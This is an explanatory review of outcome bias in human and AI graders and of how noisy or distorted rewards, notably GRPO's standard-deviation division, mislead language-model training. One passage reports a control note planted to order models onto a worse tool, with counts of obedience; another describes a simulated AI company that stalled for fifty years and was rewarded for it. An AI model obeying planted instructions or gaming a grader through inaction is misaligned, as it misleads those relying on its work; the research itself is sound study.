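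Coaches are especially useful to study because they grade their own decisions, so they don't need the final score to learn what they knew before the game. They can learn from the score whether the plan works, but that information is in the margin, and teams that win by one point have nearly the same records in the surrounding games as teams that lose by one point.

The dismissals are weaker evidence of bias in the strict sense. A board that hasn't counted injured opponents can't correct for them, so relying on results may be reasonable. But the injury records were public, and a board deciding whether to dismiss a manager had good reason to consult them. Van Ours also suggests that clubs may have to satisfy stakeholders who don't judge performance by the quality of chances. In that case, a board may dismiss a manager it knows was unlucky, and the stakeholders are the ones who are biased.

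Jedelhauser and colleagues also describe a laboratory study by Brownback and Kuhn in which the people judging could see exactly how much effort somebody had made and how lucky that person had been, yet still punished bad luck. Hidden skill probably inflates the effect in the medical cases, but this study, together with the gambles and the coaches, makes it unlikely that hidden skill explains the whole effect.

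### Why results affect the grade

Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that judging by results works well enough in daily life to become a habit, which people then apply too widely. Some of their participants explicitly defended judging by results, and many online raters effectively did the same when they told Aiyer and colleagues that outcomes should count. But people's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused their ratings, especially when they give those reasons afterwards.

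A result may also draw graders' attention to the arguments that fit it. When a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death stands out as a reason not to have operated, even for a grader who is trying to consider the decision afresh. In Experiment 2, the students rated how important each argument was. When a physician had chosen surgery, they gave more weight to the arguments for operating if the surgery succeeded than if it failed. Baron and Hershey found no reliable shift when the patient chose or when the decision was about a diagnostic test, yet the results affected the ratings of those decisions too. In the gambles, attention shifted with the result a person got but not with the result they had missed. Shifts in attention therefore explain at most part of the bias.

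Some people seem to treat luck as a personal quality. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Baron and Hershey did not test this idea directly, but they connect it to experiments by Langer, in which people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket if they had picked the number themselves.

Aiyer and colleagues tested whether a result changes what people regard as normal. Raters who read that the operation succeeded were somewhat more likely to think that most people would have chosen it. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers found that this shift accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias. They found no such role for beliefs about how responsible the decision maker was or how much outcomes should matter.

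Jedelhauser and colleagues propose that pressure leaves club boards less attention to separate luck from skill. This would explain their finding that bad luck matters more in struggling teams, but a simpler explanation is that boards dismiss a manager once their confidence falls below some threshold. An unlucky defeat could then also matter most when confidence is already close to that threshold, however carefully the board is thinking.

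Graders may also overlook how often chance alone would bring success. In *Chance neglect in performance judgments*, Hong and Henrich (2026) studied 1,387 people in China and the United States, using tasks such as predicting the sex of an unborn child, where a guess is right about half the time. Many participants underestimated how often a guess would be right. Others knew the correct rate but did not use it as a baseline when they judged an expert's predictions. This differs from outcome bias in the strict sense because it concerns a success rate, not the grade of a single decision, but it would produce a similar mistake in reviews of advisers. In the running example, an adviser who always recommended holding out would succeed 40% of the time without any skill, and a grader who ignored that figure could give the adviser credit for those successes.

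### From surgery and sport to strategy

The medical cases and gambles state the odds briefly, which is rarely possible for strategic decisions. When graders review a merger or a treaty, hindsight bias can therefore add to outcome bias, but gaps in the record also make it fair to give the result some weight. For both reasons, graders cannot correct a grade for strategic advice by simply subtracting the one or two points out of ten found in the experiments.

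The raters were also not typical of people who review strategy. They were students and online workers who had no responsibility for the decision and did not have to defend their ratings. Experience may help a little. Aiyer and colleagues cite a medical study suggesting that seniority weakens the bias, but the coaches and club boards show that experience does not reliably remove it.

Learning from experience is easier in sport than in strategy. Games come every few days, the score shows how close the result was, and a coach soon finds out whether a change worked. If professionals overreact to narrow losses under those conditions, people who make a few large decisions in a career are unlikely to do better through practice alone. This is an inference, because none of the field studies covers strategic decisions with known odds.

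The line between winning and losing has a close counterpart in negotiation, where a deal either goes through or fails. Suppose the adviser's client holds out and the bidder's board approves the offer of 12 by a single vote. If one vote had gone the other way, the client would have got nothing, but the evidence about the adviser would hardly have changed. Platt, who co-wrote the basketball study, makes a similar point in the account from Brigham Young University, saying that how far somebody missed a sales quota can help to show whether they were just unlucky.

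Some studies examine decisions closer to strategic ones. Lefgren and colleagues cite laboratory work in which results affected ratings of hypothetical military decisions and of a salesperson's choice between clients. They also cite Wolfers, who found that voters were less likely to support incumbents in hard economic times, even when the incumbents could not have caused the difficulties. Jedelhauser and colleagues describe experiments by König-Kersting and colleagues in which people evaluated investments made on their behalf with known probabilities. The evaluators rewarded good results even when they had initially disagreed with the strategy.

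People who grade their own decisions by the results can make worse decisions afterward. In an experiment by Ratner and Herbst, students chose between two investments, one with a clearly higher expected return. Most picked the better one, then learned how it had performed and chose again. After a bad result, 23% switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% after a good result.

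## How far results sway AI graders

Researchers could test an AI grader directly for outcome bias by copying the experiments on people. They would show the grader the same fully described decision in two separate sessions, once with a good result and once with a bad one. Any consistent difference between the grades would be outcome bias. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, built for simulating them with AI, provides a human baseline for the bypass case. Participants rated the decision 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death on the scale from −3 to 3, although the versions also gave different death rates.

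The studies of AI models below mostly measure something close to outcome bias. An experiment on agents' memory comes closest to measuring outcome bias itself, because it keeps the decision the same and changes only whether the decision succeeded.

### Lessons written after bad luck

Nakayashiki built 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task offers two tools that cost the same and differ only in reliability. A log lists the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The records are long enough that one more success or failure cannot change which tool is better. In half of the tasks, the log also includes a note that failures are independent, one-off events.

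The experiment has three steps. In a scripted run, an agent reads the log and uses one of the tools, which succeeds or fails as Nakayashiki has assigned. A language model reads this run and writes a lesson, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. A fresh session of the same model then receives the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, and names the tool it would use first in the next run. The note may be the lesson from that run, the lesson the model wrote when the same run had the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact about the task.

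The lesson adds no evidence about the tools beyond the log and the previous result, so a session with information about the lesson's source should make the same choice with or without the lesson. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers in total. After the better tool failed by chance, they chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs when given the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% when given the irrelevant note. The rate was also 0.4% with the lesson from a success.

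The models' choice changed only when they received both the lesson and a report that the better tool had failed. The failure alone had little effect, since the sessions with the irrelevant note also reported it. When the lesson accompanied a report that the better tool had succeeded, the models chose the worse one in 0.2% of runs. Nakayashiki did not test a note that repeated the failure without any advice, so part of the effect may come from mentioning the failure twice.

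Some of the lessons resemble what a biased human reviewer might write. In one task, Grok 4.7 wrote that the historical success rate was "a weak tie-break, not a health check", although failures were independent according to the log. The next session chose a tool that had succeeded in 119 of 180 runs over one that had succeeded in 155. In another task, however, Claude Opus 5.5 described a single failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and stayed with the better tool.

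Other lessons did harm without criticising the original decision. Qwen 3.8 Max advised switching to the other tool if the first one fails during a run, sensible advice for an agent that has to finish the job. The agent in the next session applied it to the start of a new run. Nakayashiki did not count how often this happened, so we can't tell how much of the 11.6% comes from a wrong verdict on the decision and how much from misapplied recovery advice.

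The tasks that state independence come closest to testing outcome bias in the strict sense, because a failure in them gives no reason to change tools. In those tasks, a failure raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by 4.2 percentage points more with the lesson than with the irrelevant note, compared with 18.1 points in the other tasks. Unless the log rules it out, a recent failure could mean that the tool is currently broken, so switching is not clearly a mistake. About four-fifths of the average effect therefore comes from tasks in which some caution might be defensible, even though the lesson added no evidence. The two halves used different tasks, so the difference between them does not establish how much stating independence helped.

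### Better instructions, and models that did not need them

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. One added a three-sentence *soundness note*. It instructed the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, warned that a single outcome is not by itself evidence for or against the decision, and allowed a different recommendation only if the decision had been unsound. The other was a *neutral instruction*, which used the same wording after successes and failures and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change.

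The table gives the share of next runs in which each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

| Model | Original lesson | Lesson with soundness note | Lesson from neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
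| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Both changes reduced the average effect, but neither worked for every model, and Mistral Large 4 barely responded to either. The neutral instruction worked better on average, though the soundness note worked better for Grok 4.7. The neutral instruction's gain could come from its even-handed wording or from its permission to change nothing, since it introduced both at once. An instruction that makes a model ignore bad luck might also make it ignore a tool that has really broken, but the experiment didn't test this because every failure in it was uninformative.

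Each model read lessons it had written itself, so a zero in the table could mean either that the model wrote harmless lessons or that it ignored harmful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from these failures, more often than any other model, but never chose it. GPT-6.1 Sol named it in only 2% of its lessons.

A model's resistance to planted instructions also didn't predict whether the lessons would mislead it. As a control, Nakayashiki included a note in some sessions that ordered the model to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never obeyed in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 obeyed four times, yet the lessons misled both in more than 10% of cases. A developer who tested an agent's memory only with planted commands would have missed the problem.

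Lucky successes had almost no effect. When the scripted agent had used the worse tool and it happened to work, the models chose that tool again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to showing an effect, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the note. Bad luck also mattered more than good luck for the football managers in the previous section, but here the instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat, which presupposes that something was wrong with it. The scripts also differed, since the agent gave a reason for using the better tool but none for using the worse one.

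An AI adviser with a memory could have the same problem. In the version of the running example where success brings 20, an adviser that wrote a lesson after every failure would have many chances to persuade itself to abandon the right policy. The experiment covers a single lesson, read once, so it doesn't show whether such lessons would add up or cancel out over a long series of cases.

### Hindsight in legal and medical judgments

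Judging responsibility is closer to grading than choosing a tool is. Nakayashiki describes work by Almeida and colleagues (2024), who gave language models a version of an earlier experiment on how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility. Hindsight affected the models much more than it affected people. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the finding is not a good measure of current graders.

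The effect may also be hindsight bias rather than strict outcome bias. If so, written odds, like the 40% in the running example, should reduce it.

According to the same review of the literature, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that language models' clinical judgments shifted when the models saw a patient's complete timeline, including what happened later, which is again an effect of hindsight. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) found that models making repeated choices react strongly to the most recent outcomes. This doesn't establish that models would grade a past choice unfairly, because the finding is about how they choose, and a recent outcome can be a good reason to choose differently.

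### When past verdicts decide the next one

An AI grader often sees similar past cases together with the verdicts they received. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested how much those verdicts matter. Their term "recorded outcomes" refers to whether earlier requests were approved or denied, not how those decisions later turned out, so the study measures how closely models follow precedent rather than outcome bias.

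In one case, a guest who has rented a flat for five nights wants a refund because the shower turns cold after about ten minutes. The written policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts when it saw no past cases. Yao and colleagues then showed it three past cases that were nearly identical to the request and whose facts called for denial under the policy. The model never approved the new request when those cases were recorded as denied, and always approved it when they were recorded as approved.

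Across 65 such requests under nine policies, changing the three recorded verdicts from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Yao and colleagues had selected requests that DeepSeek sometimes approved and sometimes denied, so the effect on clear cases is probably smaller. Claude Haiku 5.5 moved by 28.2 points on the same requests, GPT-6 Luna by 23.3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 11.0. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol did not detectably follow the recorded verdicts.

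Instructions only partly reduced the effect in DeepSeek. In a separate run, the effect was 39.0 points without any warning and 21.8 points when the instructions told the model that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly and to go by the written criteria. Telling the model not to rely on past decisions at all worked no better, with an effect of 29.1 points.

The past cases still swayed the six Claude and GPT models even with their verdicts removed and only the facts left. The models approved fewer requests next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial, with differences of 13 to 41 points. A guest who had ten minutes of hot water looks less deserving beside a guest who had no water at all. A grader of strategic advice might likewise mark down a reasonable recommendation because the examples beside it were outstanding.

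These findings suggest a way for outcome bias to spread. Suppose a firm keeps an archive of graded recommendations, and human reviewers gave higher marks to those that turned out well by luck. An AI grader that retrieves similar cases could copy those marks even if it was never given the result of the case it is grading. Yao and colleagues tested a simple version of this by reversing every verdict in an archive and using a keyword search to pick examples from it. DeepSeek's approval rate shifted by 24.9 points toward the wrong verdicts, while those of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not detectably shift. The archive held synthetic refund, warranty and claims cases, so applying the result to strategic advice is an inference.

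### Right answers from broken reasoning

A grader can also credit a good result without checking how somebody reached it. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) list twelve possible biases of AI judges. One is *fallacy oversight*, in which the judge ignores logical errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct.

The test starts with two answers to a maths or science question. Both reach the correct result, but one explains it more clearly. Another AI model then rewrites the clearer answer so that its reasoning makes no sense but its final result stays the same. A judge that preferred the original version of this answer should now prefer the other answer. If it still prefers the rewritten one, it has overlooked the flaw.

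Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran this test on 500 questions with two judges from the original study's period and five current ones. A judge may also change its verdict by chance when it is given the same prompt twice, so they subtracted the rate of such changes. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, kept 38% of its verdicts after the rewrite and changed 3% when the prompt was simply repeated, which leaves 35 overlooked flaws per 100.

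| Judge | Flaws overlooked per 100, beyond chance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 | 31 to 40 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 4 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 3 to 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 2 to 7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 to 4 |

Current judges miss far fewer of these flaws than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but none did better than GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Even a few misses are surprising because the flaws are so blatant. For example, one rewritten answer calculates the price of a pen using unicorn horns and "the square root of a dragon's scale".

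Errors in strategic advice are usually much harder to spot. An adviser who misreads the 40% chance as 60% will value holding out at 7.2 instead of 4.8, and every later step will look correct. A judge that rejects nonsense about dragons may still miss this, so the low figures in the table are weak evidence of how well current models would check a business case. The same five current judges were also still sensitive to style. When one answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, they changed between 29 and 38 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, although some rewrites may also have made the answer less clear.

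The test for fallacy oversight doesn't measure outcome bias, though the two are related. Both answers end with the same correct result, so a judge that looked only at results would have no reason to prefer either. To find out whether a correct result makes a judge more lenient toward bad reasoning, researchers would have to show it the same reasoning with a wrong result and compare the grades.

### Graders that already know what happened

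An organiser can keep a human grader from being swayed by a result by choosing a case the grader has never heard of and leaving the result out. This is harder with an AI grader and a historical decision, because the model's training data may include accounts of what happened next. For example, if the model grades a bank's investment plan dated August 2008, its grade could still be influenced by the collapse of Lehman Brothers that September, even if the file omits the plan's result.

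Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, measured how such knowledge enters tasks tied to a date. Jia gave 15 models monthly US economic data as published at the time and asked each for eight trading hypotheses, each with a predicted direction. Only some prompts included the date. Jia then compared how often each model predicted falls in 11 crisis months (from 2008–09, 2020 and 2022) and in 36 months from calm years.

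The data themselves may justify more pessimism in a crisis, so the undated prompts serve as the baseline. Adding only the date widened the gap between crisis and calm months by 14 to 33 percentage points in the six 2026-generation models. Four of five models from 2025 also showed a clear effect, but the three 2024 models that Jia could measure did not.

Jia also tested prompts with a false date, five and a half years from the true one. The models' pessimism tended to follow the false date. In the 2026 models, the gap was 16 to 45 points larger when Jia sorted the months by the date on the prompt than by the date the data came from. The models were therefore responding to what they remembered about a period as well as to the figures in the prompt. Jia cautions that this does not necessarily mean that a model recalls the exact result.

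Deleting the date from a case file doesn't reliably solve the problem. GPT-5.5 identified the correct year for every undated set of figures from before its knowledge cutoff. Other details can also reveal the period. For GPT-5.4-mini, contextual information added 19.4 points to the gap, while the date added 14.4. Telling models to ignore what they learned after a given date doesn't fully work either. Jia cites Li and colleagues (2026), who found that this instruction left a 52% performance gap compared with models that really didn't know.

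Using decisions whose results came after the model's training data ended can avoid the problem, but that date differs between models and can be hard to establish. Jia estimated it by asking each model what had happened in successive months and finding when its recall dropped sharply. The estimates ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Where developers had published a date, most estimates were earlier, by up to eight months, but one was a month later. A single cut-off date will therefore be safer for some models on a panel than for others. A grader with web search could also look up the result, so Jia ran every test without web search.

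*HindsightBench* measures how much knowledge of later events leaks into models' forecasts. The models did not grade anyone, so it gives no estimate of outcome bias. But it shows that leaving the result out of the prompt may not keep the grader from knowing it.

In *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026), a simulated company, with AI models playing its executives and critics, chose a strategy in each of nine successive periods from 1990 to 2040. For the six periods that began between 1990 and 2020, the company received a briefing restricted to facts known at the time. An AI judge then described what had really happened and scored the decision on five criteria. One criterion was hindsight leakage, on which a score of 10 meant that the decision showed no sign of knowledge from the future.

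Ghosh ran the simulation four times. In every run, the last three historical periods scored higher on average than the first three, by 4.3 to 10.0 points out of 100. The company may have learned from experience, or the models may simply have had more information about recent technology and picked the winners more easily. Decisions with higher total scores did tend to get worse marks for hindsight, with a correlation of −0.58 within runs, but historical cases alone can't separate the two explanations. Ghosh recommends adding fictional periods and periods later than the training data.

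The hindsight scores are weak evidence. The judge was the same model as the players in each run, there were only 24 historical decisions, and the later runs had probably been exposed to records from the first. The judge also wrote the next briefing, which gave knowledge of later events another way to leak in. One briefing for 1990 highlighted a 1989 hypertext proposal from CERN, the European physics laboratory. The proposal was already public, so including it broke no rule, but few people choosing the most important facts of 1990 would have picked it without knowing that it led to the World Wide Web. Anyone who prepares a historical case for a grader can leak the result in the same way, even if every fact is true and correctly dated.

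*Frontier Autolab* does not measure outcome bias either. Its judge is designed to compare decisions with real events, and the simulation never pairs the same decision with a different history. Outcome bias could easily occur unnoticed in this kind of grading, because a sound strategy that happened not to succeed would look like a poor one.

Deducting points for hindsight can also favor inaction, because a company that commits to very little gives a judge little reason to suspect that it knew the future. In one of the four runs, the company spent fifty simulated years on small pilot projects and never built a product. That run scored best for avoiding hindsight, averaging 7.33 out of 10 against 5.17 to 6.00 in the others, and it also had the highest average total for the historical periods.

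## When noisy rewards slow learning and when they mislead it

Suppose a developer uses no graders and sets the model's reward equal to the client's payoff. The reward still depends partly on luck. In the running example, a recommendation to hold out earns either 12 or 0, and only the average over many runs approaches its expected value of 4.8.

*Noise* is error in the reward that averages to zero for each choice, so it slows training but the average update still points the right way. A *systematic error* stays in the average however many runs the model makes, so it can move the model steadily in the wrong direction.

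### Why luck cancels on average

Many methods for training language models on rewards start from a formula called the policy gradient. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give it in essentially this form:

∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

- θ stands for the model's internal weights, and J(θ) for the average reward the model earns with them.
- ∇, the gradient, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest.
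- x is the prompt and y is the model's response.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and log is the natural logarithm.
- R(x, y) is the reward.
- E means the average over prompts and over the responses the model gives.

The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes response y more likely, and the reward sets how far the weights move that way. The result arrives only after the model has responded, so luck can change the reward but not the direction. For any given response, the update averaged over luck is therefore the same as if the developer had used the expected reward.

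We can check this on the running example with a model that has a single weight. A higher weight makes holding out more likely, and the model currently recommends each option half the time. In the simplest such model, a logistic one, the direction is +0.5 for holding out and −0.5 for accepting.

| Run | Probability | Reward | Reward × direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.5 | 6 | −3 |
| Hold out, better offer comes | 0.2 | 12 | +6 |
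| Hold out, no better offer | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The average update is 0.5 × (−3) + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = −0.3, which makes holding out less likely, as it should. With a reward of 4.8 for every recommendation to hold out, the average is 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 2.4, which is also −0.3.

Training methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward for the prompt. Han and Hu explain why this leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so the update directions sum to zero when weighted by those probabilities, and multiplying them by a constant baseline still gives zero. But subtracting 5.4, the average reward here, reduces the standard deviation of a single run's update from 3.4 to 2.1. The remaining 2.1 is about seven times the size of the average update, and all of it is luck, because every run would give exactly −0.3 if the rewards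 were expected values.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If the reward contains random errors that average to zero, the expected update is still correct, and the extra variance is at most proportional to the variance of the errors divided by the number of runs. The theorem assumes that the errors do not depend on what the model did. In the running example, the errors do depend on it, because only holding out is risky. The variance bound therefore needs adjusting, but the expected update is still correct as long as luck averages to zero for each choice.

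### Sixty-five negotiations

Call each occasion on which the client holds out a trial. After one trial, holding out looks better than the offer 40% of the time, namely whenever the 12 arrives. After several trials, it looks better if more than half of them succeeded. The number of trials needed to bring that error down to about 5% is roughly

n = (1.645 × 5.88 / 1.2)² ≈ 65

Here 5.88 is the standard deviation of the result of holding out, 1.2 is the difference in expected value between the options, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value exceeds 5% of the time. The policy gradient leads to the same figure. The single-weight model needs about 130 runs for the averaged update to point the right way 95% of the time, and it holds out in half of them, or about 65.

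The number of trials needed grows quickly as the options get closer in value. If the chance of success were 45%, holding out would be worth 5.4 on average, and it would take about 270 trials to establish that the offer of 6 is better.

A model can run 65 simulated trials in minutes. A client who faces two comparable offers a year would need more than 32 years, and a government that negotiates one comparable treaty a decade would need 650. The odds would be unlikely to stay at 40% for that long. Each trial also costs the client 1.2 on average, so 65 of them cost 78, as much as thirteen accepted offers are worth. Luck does average out over enough trials, but that is little help to someone with only five results to learn from, because holding out still looks better after five trials 32% of the time.

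Simulation solves the problem of having too few outcomes to learn from, but it can introduce a systematic error. If simulated bidders return with 12 in 55% of runs when real ones do so in 40%, holding out is worth 6.6 in the simulation instead of 4.8. More runs would repeat this error and further reinforce the wrong policy in the model.

Even noise that averages out can make a model worse, not just slow its training, if the model takes large steps based on a few noisy runs. As the model in the example improves, it holds out less often and has fewer chances to learn what holding out brings. When it holds out in only 1% of runs, the noise in a single update is about 50 times the signal, compared with seven times at the start. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) describes a related problem in control tasks. The noise grew relative to the signal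 as training approached the best policy, and performance sometimes collapsed. It did not collapse with the exact gradient.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

Timor and colleagues also proved that averaging over more runs cannot remove a systematic error in the reward if the error changes which behaviour earns more. This can happen when the size of the error depends on the response. An error that adds the same amount to every response is harmless because it acts like a baseline.

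Suppose a grader favors bold advice and adds 2 to the reward whenever the model recommends holding out. The average reward for holding out rises to 6.8, above the 6 for accepting. The table shows the chance that holding out looks better after a given number of trials.

| Trials of holding out | Reward equals the result | Reward includes a bonus of 2 for boldness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 66% |
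| 25 | 15% | 73% |
| 65 | 5% | 87% |
| 101 | 2% | 92% |

The two rewards mislead about equally often after one trial, but after a hundred trials, one nearly always leads to the right answer and the other to the wrong one.

Random mistakes by a grader are not always noise in this sense. Suppose a pass-or-fail checker randomly rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. A response that is correct with probability p then earns 0.2 + 0.7p on average. Better responses still earn more, but the difference in average reward shrinks by 30%. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) finds that such mistakes weaken the learning signal and make training settle at a worse policy. If the mistakes are more common for some kinds of answer than others, they can also change which answer earns most.

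### How a training method creates the error

A model can learn something false from a fair reward if the training method changes the reward before using it. GRPO does this when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes models overconfident when they forecast uncertain events.

In their experiments, a model outputs the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. The reward is fair in that a model scores highest on average by outputting the true probability.

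The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had a true rate of "yes" drawn at random between 0 and 1. A minimal model had to learn those rates by choosing from 99 forecasts between 1% and 99%. With standard GRPO, it learned to forecast 1% for every category with a true rate below half and 99% for every category above half. Without the division, its forecasts closely matched the true rates.

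In the second experiment, Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from real gene experiments. Researchers had reduced the activity of individual genes in human cells, and the model had to predict whether each reduction would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The test used genes that were not in the training data.

The calibration error in the table measures how far forecasts typically were from the actual frequency of "yes" answers. Bereket and Leskovec sorted the forecasts into ten bins, compared each bin's average forecast with its share of "yes" answers, and averaged the differences, giving fuller bins more weight. PPO and RLOO are other training methods that subtract a baseline and do not divide.

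| Training method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, artificial data | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

The 0.239 is about what we would expect from a model that forecasts only 1% or 99%. Categories with true rates below 50% have an average rate of about 25%, so a forecast of 1% misses by about 24 points on average. A forecast of 99% misses by about the same amount for categories above 50%.

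Accuracy hardly changed because a forecast counts as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%. Forecasts of 1% and 40% both count as a "no", so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have noticed nothing.

In the gene experiments, Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the same late stage of training as the other methods, although its reward on validation data had begun to fall early on. Stopping sooner might have reduced the error, and monitoring that reward would have revealed the problem.

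### Why the division rewards overconfidence

Suppose the true probability of an event is 70%, and half the runs in a group forecast 70% while the other half forecast 80%. They all face the same event, so they are all lucky or unlucky together.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for forecasting 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.64 |
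| Score of the 80% runs after subtracting the group average | +0.07 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Score of the 80% runs after also dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

1. The forecast of 80% does slightly better when the event happens and much worse when it does not. The heavy loss in the rarer case is what makes the honest forecast the better one on average.
2. Subtracting the group's average keeps the proportion between the small gain and the large loss, so the average score of the 80% runs is still negative.
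3. The standard deviation is small when the event happens and three times as large when it does not. Dividing by it makes the gain and the loss equal.
4. The more extreme forecast now wins in 70% of cases and loses by the same margin in 30%, so training reinforces it.
5. Once the model has moved to 80%, the same argument favours 90% over 80%. The process continues until the forecasts reach the highest value allowed.

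For events with a probability below 50%, the same steps push forecasts toward zero. Larger groups do not help, because luck affects every run in the group in the same way.

Subtracting only the average, without the division, fixes this. Bereket and Leskovec proved that a run's expected score then equals the correct score multiplied by (G − 1) / G, where G is the number of runs in the group. That factor is the same for every run, so it changes the speed of training but not its direction.

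This fault could easily spoil an adviser's recommendations. In the version of the running example where success brings 20, holding out is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds 30%. An adviser who correctly forecasts 40% values holding out at 8 and recommends it. If training has pushed that forecast down to 1%, the adviser values holding out at 0.2 and tells the client to take the 6. In the original version, where success brings 12, the chance must exceed 50%, so the same bad forecast happens to give the right advice.

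### The same fault in a choice between options

The division can also distort training when the model chooses an option instead of stating a probability. In the earlier version with 20, for example, holding out is the right advice. A group of four runs might include two that accept and two that hold out, with each gamble decided independently by chance.

| Gambles that succeed | Probability | Score for accepting, average subtracted | Score for accepting, also divided |
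|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36% | +3 | +1 |
| One | 48% | −2 | −0.27 |
| Both | 16% | −7 | −1 |
| Average | | −1.0 | +0.07 |

Accepting is worth 2 less than holding out, and without the division, training correctly moves the model away from it. The division makes training move the model slightly toward accepting instead. When holding out succeeds, it widens the spread of rewards in its group, so the division shrinks that group's scores the most.

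Larger groups do help here, because each run has its own luck and so the standard deviation varies less from group to group as the group grows. With eight runs, four of each kind, the average score already has the right sign. The error in this example also pushes the model toward caution. The next section covers how other rewards can push a model toward gambling.

### Follow-up on real events

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible answers and tested it on real events. They derived the probabilities that GRPO with the division in effect trains the model to report. For an outcome k with true probability q(k), the distorted target is

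q̃(k) = [q(k) / (σₖ + ε)] / Σⱼ [q(j) / (σⱼ + ε)]

Here σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards in a group when outcome k occurs, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The sum over every outcome j makes the probabilities add up to 1. The target equals the true probabilities only if σₖ is the same for every outcome.

For a yes-or-no question where all forecasts lie close together, the formula reduces to multiplying the true odds by the model's current odds to get the target odds. If the true probability is 70% and the model forecasts 70%, the target is about 84%. Once the forecast reaches 84%, the target is about 93%. With more than two outcomes, besides making forecasts overconfident, the distortion can flatten them or move probability from one outcome to another. The formula applies to very large groups of runs that all have the same evidence, but runs of real agents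 that search for their own evidence do not.

Ye and colleagues then trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search dated news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They compared training with and without the division on 3,188 forecasts about later events, using the Brier score. This score is the sum of squared differences between the forecast and what happened, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst.

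With the logarithmic reward that Bereket and Leskovec also used, the model scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model had scored 0.731, and giving every option the same probability scored 0.771. Training with the division therefore made the model worse at forecasting.

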